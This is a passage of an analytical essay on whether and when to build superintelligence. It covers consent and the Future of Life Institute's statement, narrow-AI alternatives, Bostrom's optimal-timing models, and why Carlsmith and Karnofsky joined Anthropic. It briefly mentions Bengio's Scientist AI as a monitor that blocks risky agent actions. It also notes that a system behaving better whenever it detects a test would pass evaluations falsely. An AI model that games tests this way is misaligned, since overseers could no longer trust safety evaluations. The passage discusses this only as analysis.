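One objection is that people never consented to most ordinary technologies either. A child with asthma who lives beside a busy road didn't agree to cars, and farm workers didn't vote on the tractor. Häggström accepts that universal vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich. He could answer that survivors can correct most mistakes, as Londoners did when they cleaned their air, but nobody would be left to correct extinction. This is a good reason to treat superintelligence differently if the risk of extinction is substantial. It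 doesn't explain why safe AI would need a vote when tractors didn't, unless the change would be far larger or faster.

A delay would also affect people who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, but nobody has asked them whether they accept a ban either. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

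Someone who argues from consent could say that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to save them from an old one. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the patient will die without the operation. That principle helps explain why a company would need permission to build a superintelligence. It gives less support to a ban, because a government that enforces one also stops willing people from working on a cure.

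If 60% of the world's eight billion people voted for superintelligence, the other 3.2 billion would face the danger without having agreed to it. Häggström accepts this problem with majority consent because he thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete prohibition, which may be going too far. He would therefore allow superintelligence if most people voted for it, and large enough benefits might persuade them to. His argument is strongest as an objection to letting a few executives decide for everyone, and much weaker as a reason never to build superintelligence.

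### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a new appeal that combined the demand for safety with the demand for consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would stay in force until two conditions were met:

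1. There is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.
2. The project has "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition would stay unless scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want something like the first condition, while Häggström's paper supports the second. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, which countries' publics count or who would decide that either condition had been met. That vagueness probably made it easier to sign, but a government would have to settle these questions before it could turn the text into law.

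Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names many of the Statement's signatories. They include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, once America's highest-ranking military officer. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

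The signatories gave different reasons. Bengio spoke of what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to favor a conditional delay. Russell said the proposal only required adequate safety measures and wasn't a ban in the usual sense. But Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Robinson feared that even pursuing superintelligence would undermine "the very foundations of our common humanity". Bengio might be glad to go ahead once both conditions were met, but Moore might still object.

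The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. That doesn't follow, since someone can want strict rules and still want their country to build superintelligence first. A poll also falls well short of the informed vote Häggström has in mind.

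### Benefits without general autonomous systems

If people could get most of AI's benefits from safer systems, they would lose much less by giving up superintelligence. Bengio and Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, have each suggested how such systems could provide those benefits.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Most leading laboratories are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio's system would try to explain what it observes and estimate how likely each explanation is to be true, without goals of its own. A doctor could ask it about a disease and get a list of possible causes, the probability of each, and the experiment most likely to show which was right. People would decide whether to run the experiment. Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent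 acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the action would be blocked if that chance was too high.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting protein structures but doesn't set its own goals. Aguirre would allow powerful tools like these but prevent people from building systems that combine all three properties. He would enforce this with limits on computing power and greater legal liability for the riskiest systems.

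Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would be more general than AlphaFold because it could answer questions in many fields. This makes it more useful but harder to keep safe. Someone could turn it into an agent by writing a simple program that repeatedly prompts it for the best next step towards a goal and carries out that step. Like other AI that understands biology, it could also help someone make a weapon, as could some of Aguirre's tools. Both proposals would still need controls on who can use the systems and for what.

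Medicine offers the best evidence that narrow AI systems can produce real benefits. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, AlphaFold2 exceeded the accuracy in 2020 that the organisers of a long-running protein-structure prediction contest had set as equivalent to experiments. Insilico's AI roughly halved the time needed to find the drug rentosertib. Neither required superintelligence, and rentosertib would still have needed testing on patients if a more general AI had found it.

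If narrow tools halved the five-year search for the hypothetical drug discussed earlier, the total time would fall from 13 years to 10.5. A general system that made the search ten times faster would cut the total to 8.5 years, so the narrow tools would save a little over half as much time. They would compare less well if general AI could also redesign the trials or find treatments that nobody had thought to look for.

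Amodei's hopes depend heavily on that last possibility. AlphaFold solved a problem that scientists had worked on for decades, but for many years nobody thought to ask whether CRISPR could edit genes. Claude's agents noticed the repeats beside the disputed enzyme during a much more open-ended search. If they did so without help from Mestre's drafts, that is some evidence that general agents can find things that narrow tools would miss. Scientist AI might find such things too if it were good at suggesting questions, but people would have to run the experiments, which would slow the work.

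Material abundance would be harder to achieve with only narrow AI tools. Amodei's hopes for 20% growth in poor countries depend on AI that can do many kinds of work without someone supervising every step. Narrow tools could improve crops or factories, but they wouldn't provide a cheap general substitute for human workers. Some supporters of restraint would be relieved, because they don't want AI to replace people.

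Yudkowsky and Soares also want to use narrow AI for medicine, along with gene therapy and cancer vaccines. For people who will die before cures arrive, they suggest preserving the brain until medicine can revive it, which is far more speculative. Their draft treaty would let the agency's 15-member council, by a two-thirds vote, exempt medical technology from the limits on training. But the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training methods, so medical AI would probably improve more slowly.

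*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) concludes that there isn't enough reason to believe superintelligence capable of solving major human problems is close. If this is right, people would lose little in the near term by waiting for it. But an immediate halt would also be less urgent, because a system that isn't close to being built can't escape control soon.

### What the 2023 signatories wanted

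In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of them why they had signed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

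Almost none of the signatories had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line." Some signatories wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public, and Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

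All the respondents also wanted AI's benefits and were hopeful about some part of the field. Phillip Isola, who works on AI at MIT, was excited about drug discovery, and the philosopher Steve Petersen imagined AI helping to produce fusion energy and cures for cancer. The respondents disagreed about how much to restrict AI. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a technology firm, didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind was reason enough not to pursue it, while Aaronson would accept a chance of up to 2%.

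Only about a quarter of the people emailed for the paper took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain themselves. The paper was also a class project without peer review. It can't show how common each motive was among the 50,000 signatories, but it does show that people signed for very different reasons. The 2025 Statement is more specific, so we can learn a little more from its signatures, but Bengio and Moore still signed the same two conditions.

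### Shared and disputed values

Benefit-driven researchers and advocates of restraint have several values in common:

- They want cures for disease and less poverty. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to speed up medical work during a halt, and Moore wants people to develop powerful tools for curing disease "rapidly".
- They want humanity to survive, unlike the e/acc founders who have no particular loyalty to biological life.
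- Some people on both sides want superintelligence itself, if it can be made safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say so plainly.

They disagree about others, sometimes within their own camp:

- **Acceptable risk.** Koppel would give up powerful AI over a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who cares more about the benefits, or about the other dangers AI might prevent, could accept more.
- **Permission.** Amodei wants democratic laws and outside scrutiny of AI companies. Häggström wants most of the world's people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.
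- **Patience.** Yudkowsky and Soares would wait decades for a safe superintelligence. A researcher who mainly wants to save people who are ill now has more to lose from waiting.
- **Human control of the future.** Robinson and Moore object to superintelligence partly because of what it would do to humanity's place in the world. Buterin shares some of that concern, even though he is enthusiastic about technology. Someone who would be happy to live among the Culture's Minds does not.

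## Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

Nick Bostrom has given two different answers to this question because he counted different people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only the people alive now and found that they would often live longer, on average, if someone launched superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of killing them all.

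He starts the second paper from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay means 62 million deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would end about eight billion lives, so cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. On this crude count, a year's delay saves lives overall if safety researchers use the year to cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

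### Everyone who might ever live

An impersonal view counts people whose existence depends on our choices as well as those who will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is much worse than delay, because it would waste all of the future rather than a little of it. The loss from delay is still large, since with advanced technology far more people could have lived far better lives during each year of delay. This is the waste in the title of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste".

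Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilisation could last a billion years and that each year would be as good as the last. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain one part in 100, on average. A delay of up to ten million years would therefore be worth it for that one point. People who are enthusiastic about technology can accept this argument, because the better they expect the future to be, the more reason they have to protect it.

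Waiting is also dangerous, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague could destroy civilisation before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom mentions two papers that account for this. In a 2021 model by D. Binder, the best time to launch is when safety is improving no faster than the other dangers are accumulating. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth might get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner. On an impersonal view, safety matters more than speed, but a long delay is better only if civilisation can survive it.

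### Forty years or 1,400

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. Someone with this view can regret extinction because it would kill eight billion people, but not because it would prevent future generations from being born.

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery that might kill the patient at once, for a disease that will kill her if she refuses.

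His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He gives the average person 40 more years without it, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. About 0.07% of people that age die each year in rich countries. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

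(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

where P is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This is true whenever P is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be about 33%.

The general version uses yearly death rates. If a fixed fraction *m* of people die each year, they live another 1/*m* years on average, so a death rate of 1/40 gives 40 years. Write *m*₀ for the death rate before launch and *m*₁ for the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if

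P < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people lived to about 150, as Amodei hopes, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left and the limit would fall to about 67%. The figure also depends on people caring only about the average number of years they have left. A 3% chance of 1,400 more years averages 42 years, which narrowly beats 40, but very few people would accept a 97% chance of dying tomorrow to get it.

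### When waiting pays

The useful question is how long to delay launching advanced AI, because launching now and never launching are not the only options. Safety researchers could use a delay to reduce the risk.

Suppose the risk is 50% and about 2.5% of people die each year, as the 40-year figure implies. Those who die during a year's delay lose an even chance of another 1,400 years. Averaged over the whole population, that is a loss of 0.025 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 17.5 years of life per person. In return, people get the year itself, plus 14 years per person for each percentage point by which the launch becomes safer. Cutting the risk from 50% to 45% would make the gain 1 + 70 = 71 years, far more than the loss, but cutting it only to 49% would make the gain 15 years, which is less than the loss.

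In general, with equal quality of life and no discounting of the future, waiting pays as long as the yearly fall in risk is greater than

*m*₀(1 − P) − *m*₁.

At a 50% risk, this comes to about 1.2 percentage points a year. The reduction needed to justify waiting grows as the launch gets safer, because people who die in the meantime miss a launch that was more likely to go well. But each year's actual reduction shrinks, because researchers remove a fraction of whatever risk remains. The time to launch is when the actual reduction no longer exceeds the reduction needed.

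Bostrom gives the formula for that moment in an appendix. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and declines continuously at a rate *r*, the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a 50% starting risk, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, it is simple arithmetic to work out the waits. If the risk declines at 10% a year, the best wait is about 9.5 years and the risk at launch is 19%. At 50% a year, the wait is about 4.8 years and the risk at launch is 5%. At 2% a year there is no wait at all, because safety improves too slowly to make up for the deaths. Bostrom's own figures for 10% and 50% are 9.4 and 3.9 years. The second is lower because he means that the risk halves every year, whereas a continuous decline of 50% a year removes only about 39% of it in the first year.

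The same formula can also account for future people. On an impersonal view, waiting is bad because something else might destroy humanity first, not because individuals die in the meantime. Suppose the yearly chance of this is 0.1% (another invented number) and the future would be so long that a delay does no other harm.

| Yearly decline in a 50% risk | Best wait, counting people alive now | Best wait, counting all future people |
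|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | About 118 years |
| 10% | About 9.5 years | About 39 years |
| 50% | About 4.8 years | About 11 years |

Two researchers who agreed about the danger and the pace of safety work could therefore disagree by decades because of a principled belief. But the differences down each column are also large, and they come from a causal belief about how fast safety research can go, which nobody knows.

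The model also exaggerates how many people will die soon. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. He assumes the rate never changes, so he needs 2.5% to give people 40 more years on average. In reality, most people die old, and much of the world is young. If *m*₀ were 0.8%, which is close to the actual rate, the best wait in the 10% case would be about 20 years instead of 9.5. The true answer is somewhat lower, because today's population will die faster as it ages. But some delay would be worthwhile at the lower rate even in the 2% case, where the model gives no wait. This correction favours restraint without any change in values.

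### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom checked how his results changed under other assumptions. The tables posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, include these waits:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
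| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years matter less the more you have | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about something because it is further in the future. At 3% a year, an ordinary rate, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as this year, and most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. In total, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The limit in the first model therefore drops from 97% to about 44%.

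If life after launch would be much better as well as longer, impatience has the opposite effect, because people want the better life to start sooner. But a better life also gives them more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it. Even if life became infinitely better, people who discount the future at 3% a year should still wait if the risk from launching starts above about 34% and falls by 10% a year.

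Most people also value a tenth extra year more than a thousandth. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He accounts for this with a standard formula from economics, using a setting from research on how people value their health. The setting assumes a fairly high tolerance for risk. Someone who followed it would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling the value of their remaining life. Many people would refuse that too, and a more cautious setting would lengthen the waits. Under Bostrom's setting, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is still about 21% when the time comes to launch.

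These averages hide large differences between people. Under the basic formula, with a 50% risk declining at 10% a year, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch within a month. Bostrom says the poor and the miserable also have reason to prefer an early launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

Many philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom concludes that this view probably favours a faster launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. He argues that this holds for poor countries despite their younger populations, because their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

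He rejects one argument for waiting, which is that a life is complete at about 70, so the old have little to gain from living longer and the young have a great deal to lose in a disaster. He thinks people undervalue old age only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

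The argument for giving priority to the worst off depends on them getting the treatments. A reader on the forum asked why rich people and rich countries wouldn't keep life extension for themselves. Even Amodei expects the poorest countries to get only part of AI's health benefits at first. If the poor would share fully in a disaster but only partly in the cures, they might have good reason to prefer a slower launch.

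### A short pause near the end

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers had built a system capable of AGI but before they released it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use its abilities in their work. Before then they would have only weaker systems to study, and later their progress would slow as they ran out of easy problems.

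He turns this into a model with several stages. In one version, the AGI already exists. Researchers cut the risk by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. For a starting risk of either 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is how long the fast progress lasts. That pause would reduce a 50% risk to about 26%. For a starting risk of 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

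Bostrom also asks what would happen if people could bring AGI forward, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version where AGI would normally take ten years to arrive and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumed rather than measured. Anthropic argued similarly in 2023 that safety researchers need the most capable models. But Bostrom's model allows a catastrophe only at launch, so it includes no risk from the pause itself. Häggström has warned that even running a powerful model to test it could be dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could check the safety work that such a system produced. If they are right, the months after AGI arrives would be a bad time to catch up on safety.

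In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it as they work. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Test results can mislead by chance, but this version assumes that a system can't cheat. A system that behaved better whenever it detected a test would pass far more often than its real risk justified.

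Bostrom stresses that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again. It might also exempt armies or become a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause is unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates that any leader is only a few months ahead, and the pause he recommends for a 50% risk lasts more than a year, so the leader would need its rivals to stop as well.

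### Objections and replies

Häggström attacked *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in *Full speed ahead!*, and his argument about consent applies to the comparison with surgery, because a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint in the discussion of the paper, that Bostrom had handed the patient's decision to a social planner. Bostrom disagreed, saying that a patient can make the final choice and still want someone to analyse the risks, and that whoever decides about AI will probably not be the person who ought to decide.

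Most of the argument on the forum was about future people. One reader called it "deeply sociopathic" to ignore them, and said earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was examining one moral view and "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks the view may deserve some weight alongside others, and that governments already come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. The reader accepted that governments favour the living, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

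Other readers defended Bostrom. One said that falling birth rates and political debate suggest that people care mainly about those already alive. This reader also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. But this is evidence about what people value, and they could be wrong.

Even a little concern for future generations makes a big difference to how long to wait before launching advanced AI. A reader recreated Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. For a 20% risk of extinction falling by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch would drop from about 19% to about 6%. The same reader found a mistake in one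 of Bostrom's tables, which lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year. Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years.

Kulveit's main objection rests only on what people alive now want. He said that besides long and pleasant lives, they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a study of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

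That last reply leaves a gap, because living people can care about what happens after they die. If a woman of 70 wants humanity to outlive her, her wish belongs in a study of what living people want, but Bostrom's models measure only the length and quality of her own life. The models also include no outcome worse than death. Another reader feared that a powerful few would make superintelligence obey them and keep everyone else in servitude forever, in which case people might dread a very long life.

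Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom considers this in the paper. If death rates fell to his post-launch level as soon as AGI became available, the best pause for a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He also says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, as one reader complained. In the discussion he said progress on ageing had been slow and AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late.

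If the narrower systems that Bengio and Aguirre have proposed could provide such a breakthrough, even someone who cared only about people alive today could accept a delay in building advanced AI.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper carelessly, as if a technically correct calculation had shown that acceleration is good, and Bostrom thought that was plausible. When another reader took the first model to mean that a 97% risk could be worth accepting, Bostrom answered that it was "not meant to show" this. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out who gains, who loses and how people feel about risk. Bostrom had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer critics who claimed that even a modest risk from AI would shorten people's lives.

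He was less careful in the paper itself. He warns there that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that the analogy fits only one moral view. Someone who read only the abstract could easily miss how much he had left out.

### Self-interest and economic growth

In a footnote to his paper on restraint, Carlsmith claims that even self-interest favours a delay of some years. Bostrom's basic model often supports this. If safety work reduces the risk at a continuous 10% a year, an average person should want to wait whenever the risk starts above about 19%. At 50% a year, that threshold falls to about 5%. Carlsmith's claim fails if the risk is already low, if safety work achieves very little, or if the person is old or seriously ill. With realistic death rates, the claim would hold more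 widely, because fewer people would die during the wait.

A researcher who wants to live to see the cures advanced AI could bring can still favour a pause of several years. But self-interest doesn't support waiting several decades for a safe superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares would, unless the risk is extremely high or people stop dying of old age in the meantime.

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but began with income instead of lifespan. In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries the same small risk of extinction every year it runs. A planner who wants the greatest total welfare decides how long to run it before switching it off for good. Bostrom reports that the best stopping time is very sensitive to how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

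An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 units of welfare, and each year of AI raises incomes enough to add 0.1 units permanently but brings a 1% risk of extinction. In the first year, the planner gains 0.1 units and risks losing 1% of 5, or 0.05, so she runs the AI. As life improves, she has more to lose. If each rise in income is worth as much as the last, she stops after about 49 years, having accepted a total extinction risk of about 39%. If each rise is worth 10% less than the one before, because extra income matters less to people who are already comfortable, she stops after six years, with a total risk of about 6%.

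Jones found that the planner would accept a much greater total risk if AI also reduced death rates. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, and a richer life is more worth prolonging. In this model, greater wealth can justify only a small risk to people who are already well off, so a large risk would have to be justified by medical benefits.

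## Whether someone else would build it anyway

Bostrom's and Jones's models each have a single decision-maker who can launch AI, delay it or switch it off, but a real laboratory has rivals. Someone who would prefer to wait may still help build advanced AI if she expects others to go ahead without her. Working at a frontier laboratory therefore doesn't prove that she wants advanced AI built for its benefits. Joe Carlsmith took a job at one in November 2025, although he thinks a wiser world wouldn't yet let his employer, or anyone else, try to build superintelligence.

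### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit percentage chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic itself could cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should "face this fact directly".

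He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and it left him more pessimistic. He describes the plan as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people can control superintelligence without first making rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, they would have to work quickly, while companies and countries compete, and rely on AI systems that they barely understand, can't easily check and perhaps can't trust.

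Carlsmith calls the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI serious, but he doesn't think they currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, even for someone entirely selfish. He thinks the only good reason to try is that someone else may build it instead. He would rather the world used capability restraint to stop everyone until people understand far better how to build it safely. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he said he was unsure about its condition of public support and might still sign. He wants advanced AI eventually because he expects humanity to need it, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its full potential, but that isn't why he took the job.

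He took the job because he thought it might be where he could do the most good, though he wasn't confident of this. A frontier company can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show others how to test for danger, and use its influence to support regulation. He also wanted to see how his ideas about alignment would work in practice.

### His answers to the objections

The most basic objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race. Carlsmith thinks it does more good, but is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation, but concedes that this is the exception, because a new employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing.

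Some advocates of restraint say people should push for it from outside AI companies, since the companies have strong reasons to resist it. Carlsmith replies that a pause mostly gives safety researchers more time, so somebody still has to do the research. He adds that a company can help the case for restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

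He also worried that the job would limit what he could say. He and Anthropic agreed that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there, and he says that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He published the statement partly so that nobody would mistake his joining for an endorsement of everything the company does.

The job could also change what Carlsmith believes. His colleagues may share the same blind spots, and his shares in the company will lose value if it puts safety ahead of profit. He plans to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. When a reader asked why he would take shares at all, he said he cared about the money he could donate and about his own freedom and family, and that he would accept the shares for now and reconsider later. But he will then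 have to judge whether the shares have affected his judgement. Outsiders can at least compare what he writes now with what he published before he joined. His 2026 paper still defends restraint.

One reader thought the statement "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning. The reader wanted him to work against the company instead, as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. Carlsmith had considered whether he might do more valuable work elsewhere but chose not to explain his reasoning, so readers can't judge the comparison his decision most depends on.

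Another reader asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. Carlsmith had written that such a time might come, but didn't say how anyone would recognise it. In a footnote, he also warns against counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when the commercial cost would be crippling, as it surely would be if Anthropic dropped out.

### Karnofsky's pause

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic about ten months before Carlsmith. He is married to Anthropic's president and so has a large financial stake in the company. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." He estimated that if people built advanced AI soon and in roughly the present way, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI would be somewhere between 10% and 90%.

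The pause he had in mind would cover general improvements in AI's abilities, production of more chips for training large models, and research into more efficient algorithms. It would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and start again before they went beyond that point. He thought this sequence of pauses and small steps could reasonably last for decades.

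He was much less sure about a partial pause. If a government banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms improve, developers could move extremely fast once the ban ended. Badly enforced rules might drive out the cautious developers and leave the reckless ones. He still thought an American limit on training with broad public support would probably be good even before other countries joined. He expected a limit imposed by executive order to do harm if the next president was likely to cancel it.

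Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, repeated that he would pause if it were up to him, and said that almost all the policies he supports would reduce the value of his wife's shares, if they affected it at all. He said much the same after joining Anthropic, in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks AI might end disease and perhaps ageing, but he expects these benefits to come by default if people avoid disaster, so he considers a substantial delay worth it.

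### The argument from inevitability

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both rely on a version of this argument:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not a careful laboratory takes part.
2. A careful laboratory at the frontier reduces the total risk of catastrophe by more than it adds.
3. The people who work there couldn't reduce the risk more by doing something else.
4. It isn't wrong to take part in a dangerous project in order to make it safer.

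Therefore, they should take part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 30% if only careless companies build superintelligence. If a careful laboratory joins them, its competition makes the others hurry, which adds 3 percentage points, but its safety work removes 5, so the risk falls to 28%. With eight billion people alive, that two-point reduction saves 160 million lives on average.

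This result hardly depends on how valuable AI's benefits are. If AI is coming anyway, people who survive will get cures and abundance whether or not the careful laboratory exists. The laboratory raises people's chance of surviving from 70% to 72%, which is an improvement whether life with AI turns out wonderful or merely tolerable. Someone who expects nothing good from AI can therefore accept the argument.

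The benefits don't cancel completely, because another laboratory might also bring them sooner. If the laboratory brought superintelligence forward by three months, and a successful launch ended all deaths from then on, about 11 million more people would live to benefit, which is a lot but far fewer than 160 million. This estimate uses Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year and allows for the 28% risk.

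The benefits matter much more if staying out might prevent superintelligence altogether. The table shows how large the chance of prevention must be for staying out to be better, with extinction scored at 0, survival without advanced AI scored at 100, and superintelligence assumed to be certain if the careful laboratory enters.

| Value of surviving with advanced AI | Staying out is better if it has this chance of preventing AI |
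|---|---|
| 100 (no better than now) | More than about 7% |
| 120 | More than 15% |
| 150 | Never |

In the last row, even careless companies offer a 70% chance of something worth 150. That averages 105, which is more than the 100 people already have. A researcher with those values would take part whether or not AI was inevitable. The other two would take part only if they were fairly sure that someone else would build it.

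### Whether an agreement could bind the rivals

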